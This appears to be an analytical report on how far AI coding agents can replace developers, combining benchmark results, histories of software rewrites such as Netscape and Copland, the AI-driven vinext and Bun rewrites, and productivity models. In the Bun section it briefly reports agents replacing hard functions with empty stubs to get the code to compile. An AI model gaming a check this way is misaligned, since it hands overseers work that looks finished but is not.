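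Epoch AI's tasks are mostly research and communication, so they are only indirect evidence about software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also shows low but rising success in a broader test, which uses freelance projects in fields from architecture to web applications. Human judges decided whether a paying client would accept each result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

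### Missing information or poor judgement

An employer can supply missing information by keeping better records. Poor judgement is harder to fix, and until models improve, someone with better judgement has to review their work. It therefore matters whether missing information or poor judgement causes more of the failures.

Lolbench gives the clearest estimate for coding. Telling Opus 5 which files and functions to work on cut its failure rate from 86% to 66%, a drop of just under a quarter, even though this gave away part of the developers' solution. ICAE-Bench also suggests that agents often have the requirements but don't use them well. In the copies of commercial products, agents sold the last item twice although the specification covered the required behaviour. GPT-6 Astra needed no inside knowledge of Epoch AI to find out why its own runs had produced no answers.

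Better information would probably prevent more of the rejections in METR's study, though not all of them, because maintainers can write down many of their conventions. FrontierCode gives agents the project's guidelines on style and testing, but the agents still make changes that maintainers would refuse. The stated purpose of the LOG_WARNING request was to bring all warnings under one function, so a careful programmer could have inferred that every line of a warning should go through it.

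On these benchmarks, missing information probably explains less than half of the gap. But such experiments are bound to underestimate its effect, because researchers need a requirement in writing before they can hide it from an agent and grade the agent on it. Knowledge that exists only in an employee's head rarely gets into a benchmark, and an old company may depend on a lot of it.

Using information also takes judgement. An agent with access to every email the invoicing company ever received would still have to realise that a complaint from 2023 matters for today's ticket. Naur's second group had the relevant passages in its documentation but didn't use them. If agents behave the same way, full access to company records will help less than its supporters expect, at least until agents get better at recognising what is relevant.

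Some requirements aren't in any record because nobody knows them yet. For example, an agent with access to every document at Scalyr could not have looked up the company's later change of strategy. The coding benchmarks can't test whether agents would discover such requirements, because they all fix the goal in advance. A company could test this by giving agents its support emails and usage figures, asking them what to build next, and comparing their proposals with its managers' plans a year later.

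## What software history shows about tools, launches and rewrites

Since the 1950s, people have repeatedly expected that a new tool would require them to do little more than describe the program they want. Several of these tools took over whole categories of tasks, but companies kept hiring programmers. The history of product launches and replacements is more relevant to agents, because some teams failed at these projects even though they knew how to do the individual tasks.

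### Earlier attempts to automate programming

Early programmers punched every machine instruction into paper tape. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, who worked at a US Army proving ground, wrote a paper asking whether "automatic programming" was feasible. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains that he meant a program that would punch the right holes when the programmer entered a short code such as CLA. People later used the phrase for compilers of languages such as FORTRAN. Parnas concluded from these examples that the term had only ever meant a higher-level language, and Brooks shared this view.

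Parnas wrote this when he resigned from a panel on the computing for a planned US missile defence system. He expected no help from programs that generate software from a specification, because nobody knew enough about the enemy's missiles and decoys to write a reliable one.

IBM's FORTRAN team predicted in 1954 that its language would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The compiler, released in 1957, took over choosing machine instructions and memory locations, and one line of FORTRAN could replace a dozen or more instructions. Programmers used the time they saved to write larger programs, which still had bugs.

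Fourth-generation languages spread in the late 1970s and 1980s. With one of these languages, a manager could ask for last month's sales by region, and the system worked out how to find and add up the figures. James Martin promoted the idea in his 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers*. These languages removed much routine work from writing reports and database queries, but companies still needed programmers for most of their larger systems.

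CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools followed in the late 1980s. Developers drew diagrams of a company's data and processes, and the tool checked them for contradictions and generated some of the code. Vendors promised that developers would maintain the diagrams instead of the code. In 1992 Chris Kemerer cited an estimate that 70% of CASE tools were no longer used a year after they were introduced.

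The number of programmers, systems analysts and computer scientists in the US grew from about 720,000 in 1983 to about 2.5 million in 2000, according to US labour statistics. Cheaper computers and the rise of the web explain much of this growth, so the figures don't show that the tools created jobs. But demand for software grew faster than the tools reduced the work needed to produce it.

The number of programmers after 1957 is weak evidence about what will happen once a tool can also test and repair its own work. A compiler can't plan a job, and a CASE tool couldn't find out why a program it had generated crashed. Agents do both, though not always well. Past products are more informative because they show what work a project involves, whoever does it.

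### Brooks's ninefold ladder

Newspapers sometimes reported that two programmers in a garage had outdone a large company's team. Fred Brooks began *The Mythical Man-Month* by asking why companies didn't then replace their teams with such pairs. He answered that the pair and the team usually make different things.

The pair makes a program that they can run on their own computer. A product is a program that other people can also run, repair and extend. It has to handle any reasonable input and needs thorough tests and documentation. Brooks estimated that making a product takes at least three times as much work as making the program alone. Turning the program into a component of a larger system also triples the work, because it has to follow exact interfaces, stay within memory and time limits, and run correctly with all the other components. A program that is both a product and a system component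 therefore takes nine times as much work as the original.

The owner of the invoicing company might spend an afternoon writing a script that exports her own unpaid invoices. By Brooks's estimate, building an export button that every customer can use, inside a program that also prints invoices and takes payments, would take about nine afternoons.

If a tool did the first afternoon's work for nothing but left the rest unchanged, the job would shrink from nine units to eight, and the whole project would go only

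9 / 8 = 1.125

times as fast. For a tenfold gain, the tool would also have to do nearly all the testing, documentation and integration. Brooks's factors are rules of thumb and not measurements, but they explain why an impressive program built in an afternoon is poor evidence that a product is nearly finished. Agents can also work on the other eight units. How much of those units they can do is a question that earlier tools hardly raised.

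### Netscape

In January 1998 Netscape was losing browser users to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and it announced that it would publish its browser's source code. The Mozilla project started on 31 March and planned an ordinary upgrade from version 4 to version 5. Mitchell Baker, in *The Mozilla Project*, recalls that the inherited code was several generations old and fragile from repeated patching. In late 1998 Netscape decided to replace the layout engine, the part that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen.

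As the new engine, Gecko, matured, the team found that other major parts needed rewriting too, and they eventually replaced almost all the code of the browser and email program. Brendan Eich, a founder of Mozilla, mentions two parts that survived: the JavaScript engine and a library that lets the program run on different operating systems.

Netscape never released version 5. Mozilla's *Project History* dates Netscape 6 to 14 November 2000, and Eich recalls that the engineers begged managers not to ship it yet. Mozilla 1.0, which he considers the first good version, followed in June 2002. He says anyone sane could have seen in October 1998 that the rewrite would take three or four years.

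Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000) made Netscape the standard warning against rewrites. Spolsky argued that old code looks ugly partly because it is full of bug fixes. A strange line may be there because the program once crashed when a user pulled out a floppy disk at the wrong moment. Each such bug took weeks of use to find, and a team that starts again throws away what it learned. The company also has nothing new to sell for years, so it can't respond to competitors. Spolsky recommended reorganising the old code piece by piece while keeping it working.

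Netscape's history fits the second half of this argument better than the first. The company spent years without a competitive new version. Its developers also had to rediscover hidden behaviour, since many web pages depended on the mistakes of older browsers, and Gecko needed a special mode to imitate those mistakes. But this doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the delay. The project kept expanding, and Eich says the early Gecko team used far too much abstraction, which took years to remove.

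It is harder to establish how much the rewrite contributed to Netscape's defeat. Jamie Zawinski, another founder of Mozilla, resigned in April 1999. He wrote in his resignation statement that Netscape should have shipped version 5 within six months of releasing the source code (reported for CNET by Festa, 1999). That deadline was the end of September 1998, so by his standard the project was already late when the rewrite began. Cybercultural's *1999* puts Internet Explorer's share at up to 80% by the end of 1999, 14 months after the decision to rewrite. Microsoft gave its browser away with Windows, and a US court later found that it had broken the law in its campaign against Netscape. Netscape would have faced this competition even if it had rewritten the browser in six months.

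Eich says a near-total rewrite is usually a big mistake for a company with a product on the market, but he thinks this one helped Mozilla. Firefox, released in November 2004, was based on the new code. The rewrite was a long-term success for Mozilla because an open-source project could wait, but it was a disaster for Netscape, which needed a product in 1999. Faster coding would have shortened the gap between releases, but managers would still have had to control the scope and decide when the browser was good enough to release.

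### From Copland to Mac OS X

By the early 1990s Apple also needed to replace old code. On a Macintosh, one faulty program could crash the whole computer, because the operating system didn't stop programs from changing each other's memory. In 1994 Apple announced a new system called Copland.

The individual techniques were familiar, since other operating systems had protected memory for years. Using them in Copland was difficult because existing Mac programs relied on reading and changing the system's own data. Blocking that access would break those programs, and customers had bought their Macs to run them. Apple's compromise was to put all ordinary programs in one shared area of memory, where they could still crash each other. Copland would therefore have lacked part of the protection that was a main reason for building it.

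Apple gave a first test version of Copland to about 50 developers in November 1995. Cult of Mac reports that Apple kept postponing the full release and added features to justify the delays, which made the project larger. By 1996, 500 engineers were working on Copland at a cost of $250 million a year. Apple cancelled it that August.

The need for compatibility forced awkward compromises in the design, and Apple's managers let the scope grow. These were evidently bigger problems than a shortage of people to write code. Cheap code would have saved the company a lot of money, but it might have encouraged managers to add even more features.

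On 20 December 1996 Apple announced that it would buy Steve Jobs's company NeXT for $400 million and base the next Mac operating system on NeXT's, which had been on sale since 1989 and already had protected memory. The purchase looks obviously right today, but it didn't in February 1997, when *Apple's next move misses the mark* (Alsop, 1997) argued in *Fortune* that Apple had done the wrong thing.

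Apple's first plan required other software companies to rewrite their Mac programs for NeXT's interfaces. Adobe, Microsoft and other important developers were unwilling, and few people would have wanted the new system without their programs. In 1998 Apple changed its plan and created Carbon, a version of the old Mac interfaces that worked on the new system, so that developers could adapt their existing programs instead of rewriting them. To run programs that nobody adapted, Apple included a complete copy of the old system inside the new one.

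Apple released Mac OS X in March 2001. The first version was slow and couldn't play DVDs, and Apple didn't make it the default on new Macs until January 2002. Until then, Apple could sell Mac OS 8 and 9, which included some work from Copland. Netscape had no comparable stopgap. Spolsky notes that Microsoft also survived a failed rewrite, of Word, because it had never stopped working on the old version.

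When Apple bought NeXT in December 1996, it got a working modern operating system, which is roughly what a very fast coding agent might have given it. Apple still needed more than four years to turn it into a Mac operating system. Some of that time went on ordinary programming, including Carbon and a new graphics system. Coding agents could have sped up this work and made it cheaper for Adobe to adapt Photoshop. But Apple also lost over a year to a plan that its most important partners wouldn't accept, and it found this out by talking to them.

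### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, started in 2005 and soon outgrew its software. Much of the site's logic was in stored procedures, small programs inside the database, and a single large database is hard to spread over more machines. The Next Platform reports that Etsy considered rewriting the site in Python or Java, but chose to build a layer between the website and the database called Sprouter, short for "stored procedure router".

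Etsy finished Sprouter in under a year, released it in autumn 2008 and gave up on it within about six months. *The Etsy Saga*, High Scalability's summary of a 2011 talk by the Etsy engineer Ross Snyder, describes what went wrong. Developers wrote the website, database administrators wrote the stored procedures, and a third group deployed the code. Sprouter preserved these divisions, as Conway would have predicted, so developers still had to wait for an administrator whenever they needed something from the database. It also cached internal labels for the stored procedures that became invalid with each update, and nearly every release took the site down. Etsy never added the features Sprouter needed to spread data over several machines, so the database remained a single point of failure.

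In Laughing Meme's *Code has always been the easy part*, Kellan Elliott-McCrea recalls that when he joined Etsy in 2010 to run engineering, the team was two years into a rewrite and had not shipped a feature for customers in that time. It was pursuing two elegant but incompatible architectures. He stopped this work and had everyone standardise on PHP, a plain and widely known language.

These accounts differ in places. Snyder dates Etsy's change of direction to spring 2009, a year before Elliott-McCrea arrived, and The Next Platform presents Sprouter as the alternative to a rewrite. But they agree that work on the architecture crowded out work for customers. This was less dangerous for Etsy than for Netscape because Etsy had no rival like Microsoft. *One Of The Best DevOps Talks On IT Transformation* (Kim, 2012) reports that sales on the site rose from about $87 million in 2008 to $307 million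 in 2010.

Etsy's trouble with Sprouter came mostly from strategy and organisation. Etsy wrote the code quickly enough, but the design didn't solve the problem, and the engineers later disagreed about what should replace it. Agents could have built both proposed replacements in a few weeks, which might have settled the dispute sooner but would also have given Etsy two more systems to run.

Replacing Sprouter gradually worked. A couple of engineers built the replacement alongside their other work. The team moved parts of the site over one at a time, watched calls to Sprouter fall to zero, and deleted it in spring 2011.

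The music shop CD Baby had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In January 2005 its founder, Derek Sivers, announced that he would scrap more than 100,000 lines of untidy PHP and rewrite the site in Ruby on Rails, a newer framework. His post *7 reasons I switched back to PHP after 2 years on Rails* (sive.rs, 2007) describes how he hired one of the world's best Rails programmers and gave up after two years. He then used what he had learned to rewrite the site in PHP by himself in about two months. So a complete rewrite can be quick even without AI if the programmer knows exactly what to build, though Sivers took two years to learn that for his site.

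### Next.js rebuilt in a week

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, developed by the hosting company Vercel. Cloudflare, a Vercel competitor, found it hard to run Next.js sites on its own servers. Cloudflare and other companies had tried to recreate the framework without success. Faulkner describes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* how he tried again in February 2026 by directing AI models. The result, vinext, took about a week and cost roughly $1,100 in model use.

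Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, first spent a couple of hours with Claude deciding what to build, in what order and with which abstractions. He then gave the agents one task at a time, such as recreating the functions that return the current page's address. An agent wrote the code and tests, and Faulkner merged the change if the tests passed or sent back the errors if they failed. Other agents reviewed the changes. Some changes were wrong because they didn't behave like Next.js. Faulkner corrected the agents regularly, set priorities and decided when to abandon an approach.

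The agents could draw on extensive documentation for Next.js, and the models' training data included years of questions and answers about the framework. The team copied tests directly from the Next.js project and ended up with more than 2,000 tests in total. It also built on Vite, an existing tool that did much of the hard work of turning source files into a website. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much worse if any one of the documentation, the tests, Vite or a sufficiently capable model had been missing.

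At launch, vinext covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers developers. It could not yet generate fixed pages in advance, which many Next.js sites rely on. In an early comparison on one application with 33 routes, vinext prepared the site for release up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js. A US government team was already using it for a test version of one website. But Cloudflare called vinext experimental and untested with heavy traffic, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) repeated that warning.

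Coding speed does seem to have been the main obstacle to the earlier attempts. Cloudflare knew what it wanted, but the work had been too much for whole teams. Directing agents for a week produced a working program with good tests. In Brooks's terms, however, most of what would make it a dependable product was still to be done. The missing 6% may also be harder than the rest, and tests taken from Next.js can't reveal behaviour that websites depend on but Vercel never tested.

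This is also a case Parnas did not expect. He doubted that a computer could produce an efficient program from a specification that describes what the program should do but not how. Vercel's documentation and tests are largely this kind of specification, and the agents' version was faster than the original in the one comparison Cloudflare published.

### Bun translated in eleven days

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Until 2026, its main code was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun's developers kept finding crashes and leaks where somebody had released the same memory twice or forgotten to release it. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes automatically.

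*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner translated all of Bun into Rust in May with an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, which he could never have justified.

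The most important decision was to keep the same architecture in the Rust version, follow the Zig code almost line by line, and leave any redesign for later. Sumner also decided to translate everything at once. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the agents recorded the answers in a guide. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that the guide's instructions make sense to a Rust expert.

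Sumner first tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. Within two minutes of starting on the rest, the agents were undoing each other's uncommitted changes in the shared files. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output for such problems.

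Bun had an unusually good test suite, with about 60,000 tests and more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked whether Bun was in Zig or Rust. Willison (2026) considers this crucial, because any version of Bun had to pass the same tests. The agents' version passed all of them on every supported platform, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped. heise's *AI Porting* quotes him as saying on 5 May that there was a "very high chance" he would throw all the code away, but he merged it on 14 May.

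The new version has worked well in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June and starts about 10% faster on Linux. The cloud service Prisma Compute also uses it. In a test that processed a small project 2,000 times, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one used 0.6. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

The translation also introduced 19 known regressions, all since repaired, even though the code had passed every test. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a value and added a file to a list. The equivalent line in Rust runs only in developers' test builds, so the file was never added to the list in the version for users. In another, an agent left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Spolsky warned about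 this kind of hidden behaviour, but a rewrite from scratch would probably have produced far more of these regressions.

On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was still available to the public only as a test release. The team had spent part of that time on 11 rounds of security review, automated testing with random inputs, and further improvements. Preparing a stable release therefore took at least five times as long as the 11 days it took to write the code and pass the tests.

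The Bun rewrite is also the clearest support for Parnas in 40 years. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, because the agents' specification was a complete program in one high-level language. The agents translated it into another, which is roughly what compilers do, but they did much more than a compiler can. They chose how to express each idea in Rust, and found and fixed thousands of their own mistakes.

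### What cheap code would have changed

The table compares the five projects.

| Project | Time | What the team could copy or test against | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape to Mozilla 1.0 | October 1998 to June 2002 | The old browser and existing web pages | Growing scope, no competitive product in the meantime |
| NeXT's system to Mac OS X | December 1996 to March 2001 | A finished operating system and existing Mac programs | Compatibility, agreement of other companies |
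| Etsy's new architecture | 2008 to 2011 | The running website | Choice of design, division between teams |
| Next.js to vinext | One week to an experimental release | Documentation and the original tests | Behaviour that the agents misunderstood |
| Bun from Zig to Rust | 11 days to merge, then at least eight weeks | The complete old code and its tests | Differences between the languages that tests missed |

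Agents greatly weaken one of Spolsky's two objections to rewrites. A company that can translate its product in 11 days doesn't have to stop selling or improving it for three years. If the result is bad, the company has lost some money and a couple of weeks, and can keep the old version. Sumner could therefore try a translation even while expecting to throw the code away. By the time Netscape's managers could judge their new browser, they had already given up the upgrade of the old one.

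Agents weaken the other objection only under some conditions. Bun kept its accumulated bug fixes because the agents translated them line by line, including fixes whose reasons nobody remembered. A redesign can't do this, since someone has to decide which odd lines still matter. Good tests help, but most old programs don't have a million checks. A company without them could have agents generate tests from the old program, as ProgramBench did, but those tests would cover only the situations the agents tried.

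Agents make compatibility cheaper to achieve, but it still depends partly on other people's agreement. With agents, Adobe might have adapted its programs to NeXT's interfaces for a small fraction of the cost, and Apple's first plan might have worked. But Adobe would still have had to believe the new system would succeed. Apple's customers would also have had to replace or update programs whose makers had gone out of business.

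Automation changes strategy least. An agent couldn't have given Netscape a way to charge for a browser while Microsoft gave one away, although it might have helped the company notice the problem earlier. Cheap code may even make weak management more dangerous. Apple's managers stopped Copland partly because it cost $250 million a year. A project that costs a hundredth as much can continue for longer before anyone has to ask whether it still makes sense.

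These examples are a biased sample, and the old cases are biased differently from the new ones. People remember Netscape and Copland because they failed spectacularly, while thousands of companies replaced old systems without anyone writing about it. An essay by Herb Caudill compares six rewrites, including those of Netscape, Gmail, Basecamp and the invoicing service FreshBooks. According to Slashdot's summary, *Lessons From Six Software Rewrite Stories*, Caudill concludes that companies have options besides keeping their old code or throwing it away. FreshBooks, for example, launched its new product under another name, BillSpring, to see whether strangers would buy it. Basecamp kept its old versions running for the customers who liked them.

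The agent-led cases are biased the other way, towards success, because companies rarely write about rewrites their agents failed to finish. Sumner's employer sells the model he used, and Cloudflare competes with Vercel, so both had reasons to present their projects favourably. Each project also had an exceptionally well-qualified person in charge. Comparing famous failures by people with published successes by agents therefore exaggerates what agents have changed. The speed and low cost of the two projects are hard to dispute, but two cases are too few to tell how often such projects succeed.

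Both also had a finished product to imitate. Of the older projects, only part of Mac OS X came close to having one. A fairer test of whether agents could have saved Netscape would be to have them redesign a large product whose old behaviour nobody fully understands, while competitors keep improving their own products.

When code takes little work to write, it is also easier to avoid a complete rewrite. *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"* (Landley, 2007) says that Linux developers usually turn old code into new through a series of small steps that each leave a working system. Etsy removed Sprouter in much the same way. Sumner rejected this approach for Bun because it requires a lot of temporary code to connect the old parts with the new ones. But agents can write that code with little human work and delete it later, and the company learns from real users after every step whether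 it has missed something.

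## How far agents can substitute for developers

Sumner estimates that agents translated Bun about 33 times as fast as three engineers would have. But if a hand translation would also have needed eight weeks or more of further work before a stable release, the whole job went at most about six times as fast. Both the gain from agents and the number of developers a project still needs depend heavily on the work that agents don't speed up.

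### Amdahl's law on a software schedule

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The factor can't exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large *s* gets. Brooks calculated the same limit for tools that remove accidental difficulties.

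In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks gave a rule of thumb for scheduling a software project: one third for planning, one sixth for coding, one quarter for testing the components and one quarter for testing the whole system. The table uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster the whole project would finish if agents did some of this work instantly.

| Work that takes no time | Share of the schedule left | Speed of the whole project |
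|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5/6 | 1.2 times |
| Coding and component testing | 7/12 | 1.7 times |
| Everything except planning | 1/3 | 3 times |

Agents could get near these limits without working instantly. If planning took as long as before but agents did everything else ten times as fast, the project would go 2.5 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another and that the human stages take as long as they used to. Planning may take less time if agents build quick prototypes, and checking may take longer because agents produce more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company once employees were merging far more code. A company can also use the time saved to add features instead of releasing the product sooner.

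### One weak step

Amdahl's law deals with time and ignores quality. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 deals with quality. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product takes *n* steps, and its value is

V = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where *B* is the value of a perfect product and each *q*, between 0 and 1, is how well someone did one step. If any step scores zero, the product is worthless however good the others are.

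Suppose a program takes five steps, and its value is €1 million multiplied by the quality of each step, where 1 is perfect. If every step is done at 0.8, the program is worth €328,000, and a developer who raises the design step to 0.9 adds €41,000. The same improvement adds €100,000 if agents do the other four steps perfectly, but only €13,000 if they do them at 0.6. Automation therefore makes the remaining human work more valuable if it improves the other steps, and less valuable if it makes them worse.

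"O-Ring Automation" (2026), by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, extends the model. In their version, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so each step a machine takes over leaves her more time to do the others well. Whether it pays to automate one step then depends on which others the firm has already automated. Forecasts based only on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do will overstate job losses. But the worker benefits only while she does some step better than the machine, so her pay could rise as most of the steps are automated and fall steeply at the end.

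An employer also has to be able to separate the tasks. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu distinguish weak bundles, which a firm can split between workers and machines with little loss, from strong bundles, which lose a lot when split. At the invoicing company, translating the button labels is easy to separate from the other work. Finding a fault and repairing it are hard to separate, because whoever found the fault already knows most of what the repair requires. A strong bundle protects the developer only from agents that can't do all of it.

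The O-ring model assumes that no later step can make up for a bad earlier one. This assumption often fails in software, because a test can expose a coding mistake and an agent can fix it right away. It holds better when a team builds a program for a problem that customers don't have, since good code can't make up for choosing the wrong problem.

### When human effort grows with the project

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers how much human effort a project needs as it gets larger. The model treats a project as a series of *E* decisions. A fraction *ν* of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also check the agents' work, correct it and divide the project into pieces. Total human effort is

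H = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

where the last three terms in the brackets are also amounts of effort per decision. If a tenth of decisions are novel and the other three terms add up to 0.05, a project of 1,000 decisions takes 150 units of human effort and one of 10,000 takes 1,500. Better agents reduce the terms in the brackets, but effort remains proportional to size until all four reach zero. Then it suddenly stops growing with the project at all.

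Liang concedes that the proportionality follows almost trivially from five assumptions: the decisions are roughly independent, each is either novel or routine, checking takes effort in proportion to the output, people know what they want from the start, and the agent doesn't learn during the project.

Software projects can violate nearly all of the model's assumptions. A decision to store the exact amount of every payment settles many later decisions about letters and reports. Tests can do much of the checking without a person. Sumner planned the translation of Bun in about three hours, and a program twice the size would probably not have needed twice as much planning. The Bun translation fits the model's extreme case, since it had almost nothing new to decide and a million automatic checks. For a new product, however, assuming that people know what they want understates the human work, because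 customers will want new things when they see each version. Liang thinks learning during a project is the most likely reason the model would fail.

The model also predicts smaller teams, because people with faster agents produce more work for their colleagues to integrate. In one example, the team size that finishes soonest falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten. Calendar time falls much less, from 100 units to 55. Liang chose the coordination costs instead of measuring them, so 18 is only an illustration. With no extra integration cost, the fastest team has 32 people and finishes in 32 units. By this model, agents that could reliably integrate their own work would save a lot of time even if people still made every novel decision.

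### What trials and company records show

METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on developers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This result applies to the tools of that time.

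METR (2026) reported a follow-up trial in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, and another never finished any task that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

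In November, METR avoided this selection problem by giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model further on new data. Each used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This result compares two generations of models, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

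A developer can finish tasks faster without the company releasing any more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tickets and features rose only slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tickets don't seem to have become bigger, judging by how long a model predicted each would take.

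Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. But Amdahl's law predicts a small effect even without slower, stricter reviews. On Brooks's schedule, making coding 30% faster would speed up the whole project by only 4%, which is too small a gain for this study to detect. The study's figures are also averages over whole firms, including developers who rarely used the agents.

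The evidence from the leading AI companies looks very different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of such a company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

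The two studies are compatible. Anthropic's staff use the newest models for nearly everything, are unusually good at directing them, and can measure much of their progress with automatic tests. An ordinary firm in 2025 had weaker agents, and more of its work depended on customers. A model's benchmark scores are also a different kind of output from a finished feature.

### Why the share of AI-written code is a poor measure

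By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. This share doesn't mean that people do only a fifth of the work and therefore get five times as much done. Compilers have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers still have plenty to do.

Suppose a developer spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing code. An agent now writes 80% of her lines, which saves 96 minutes, but she spends an extra hour explaining what she wants and reviewing the result. The same work takes her 7 hours 24 minutes, so she is only 8% faster even though the agent writes most of her code.

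Counting the total amount of code is somewhat better, because it shows whether people produce more than before. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note on METR's site with which some colleagues disagree, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is

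output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

and *a* is one half if researchers used to spend half their time coding. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive, even if AI is no help with anything else.

The result holds only if the new lines are as valuable as the old ones. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they had AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the same formula gives 2.1. If, after that adjustment, half of the remaining code is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the formula gives 1.5. Kwa still thinks the figure is above two.

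Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research staff in March, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating their own speed-up.

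### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that a leading lab would choose over its human coders if it could have only one or the other. A lab with such an AI could still want to employ developers alongside it, because they might catch expensive mistakes or make better plans.

At first, AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028. But nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed about how much horizon growth would speed up. Newman's extrapolated dates have the same two weaknesses.

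In August, the AI Futures Project added two other kinds of evidence, uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is how much faster a lab's engineers code with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, the actual gain. If the uplift is now *u* and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the time until then is

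doubling time × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table gives the results for other values.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | late 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | spring 2029 |
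| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The two lowest uplifts come from METR's follow-up trial, which probably underestimated the gain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The shorter doubling time comes from surveys at Anthropic, where the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for an unusually strong new model. Some of that growth may come from a change in measurement, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

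The leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. In the revenue method, the forecasters guess how much such a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder, and extend this trend to that amount. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but less closely related to coding. It also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

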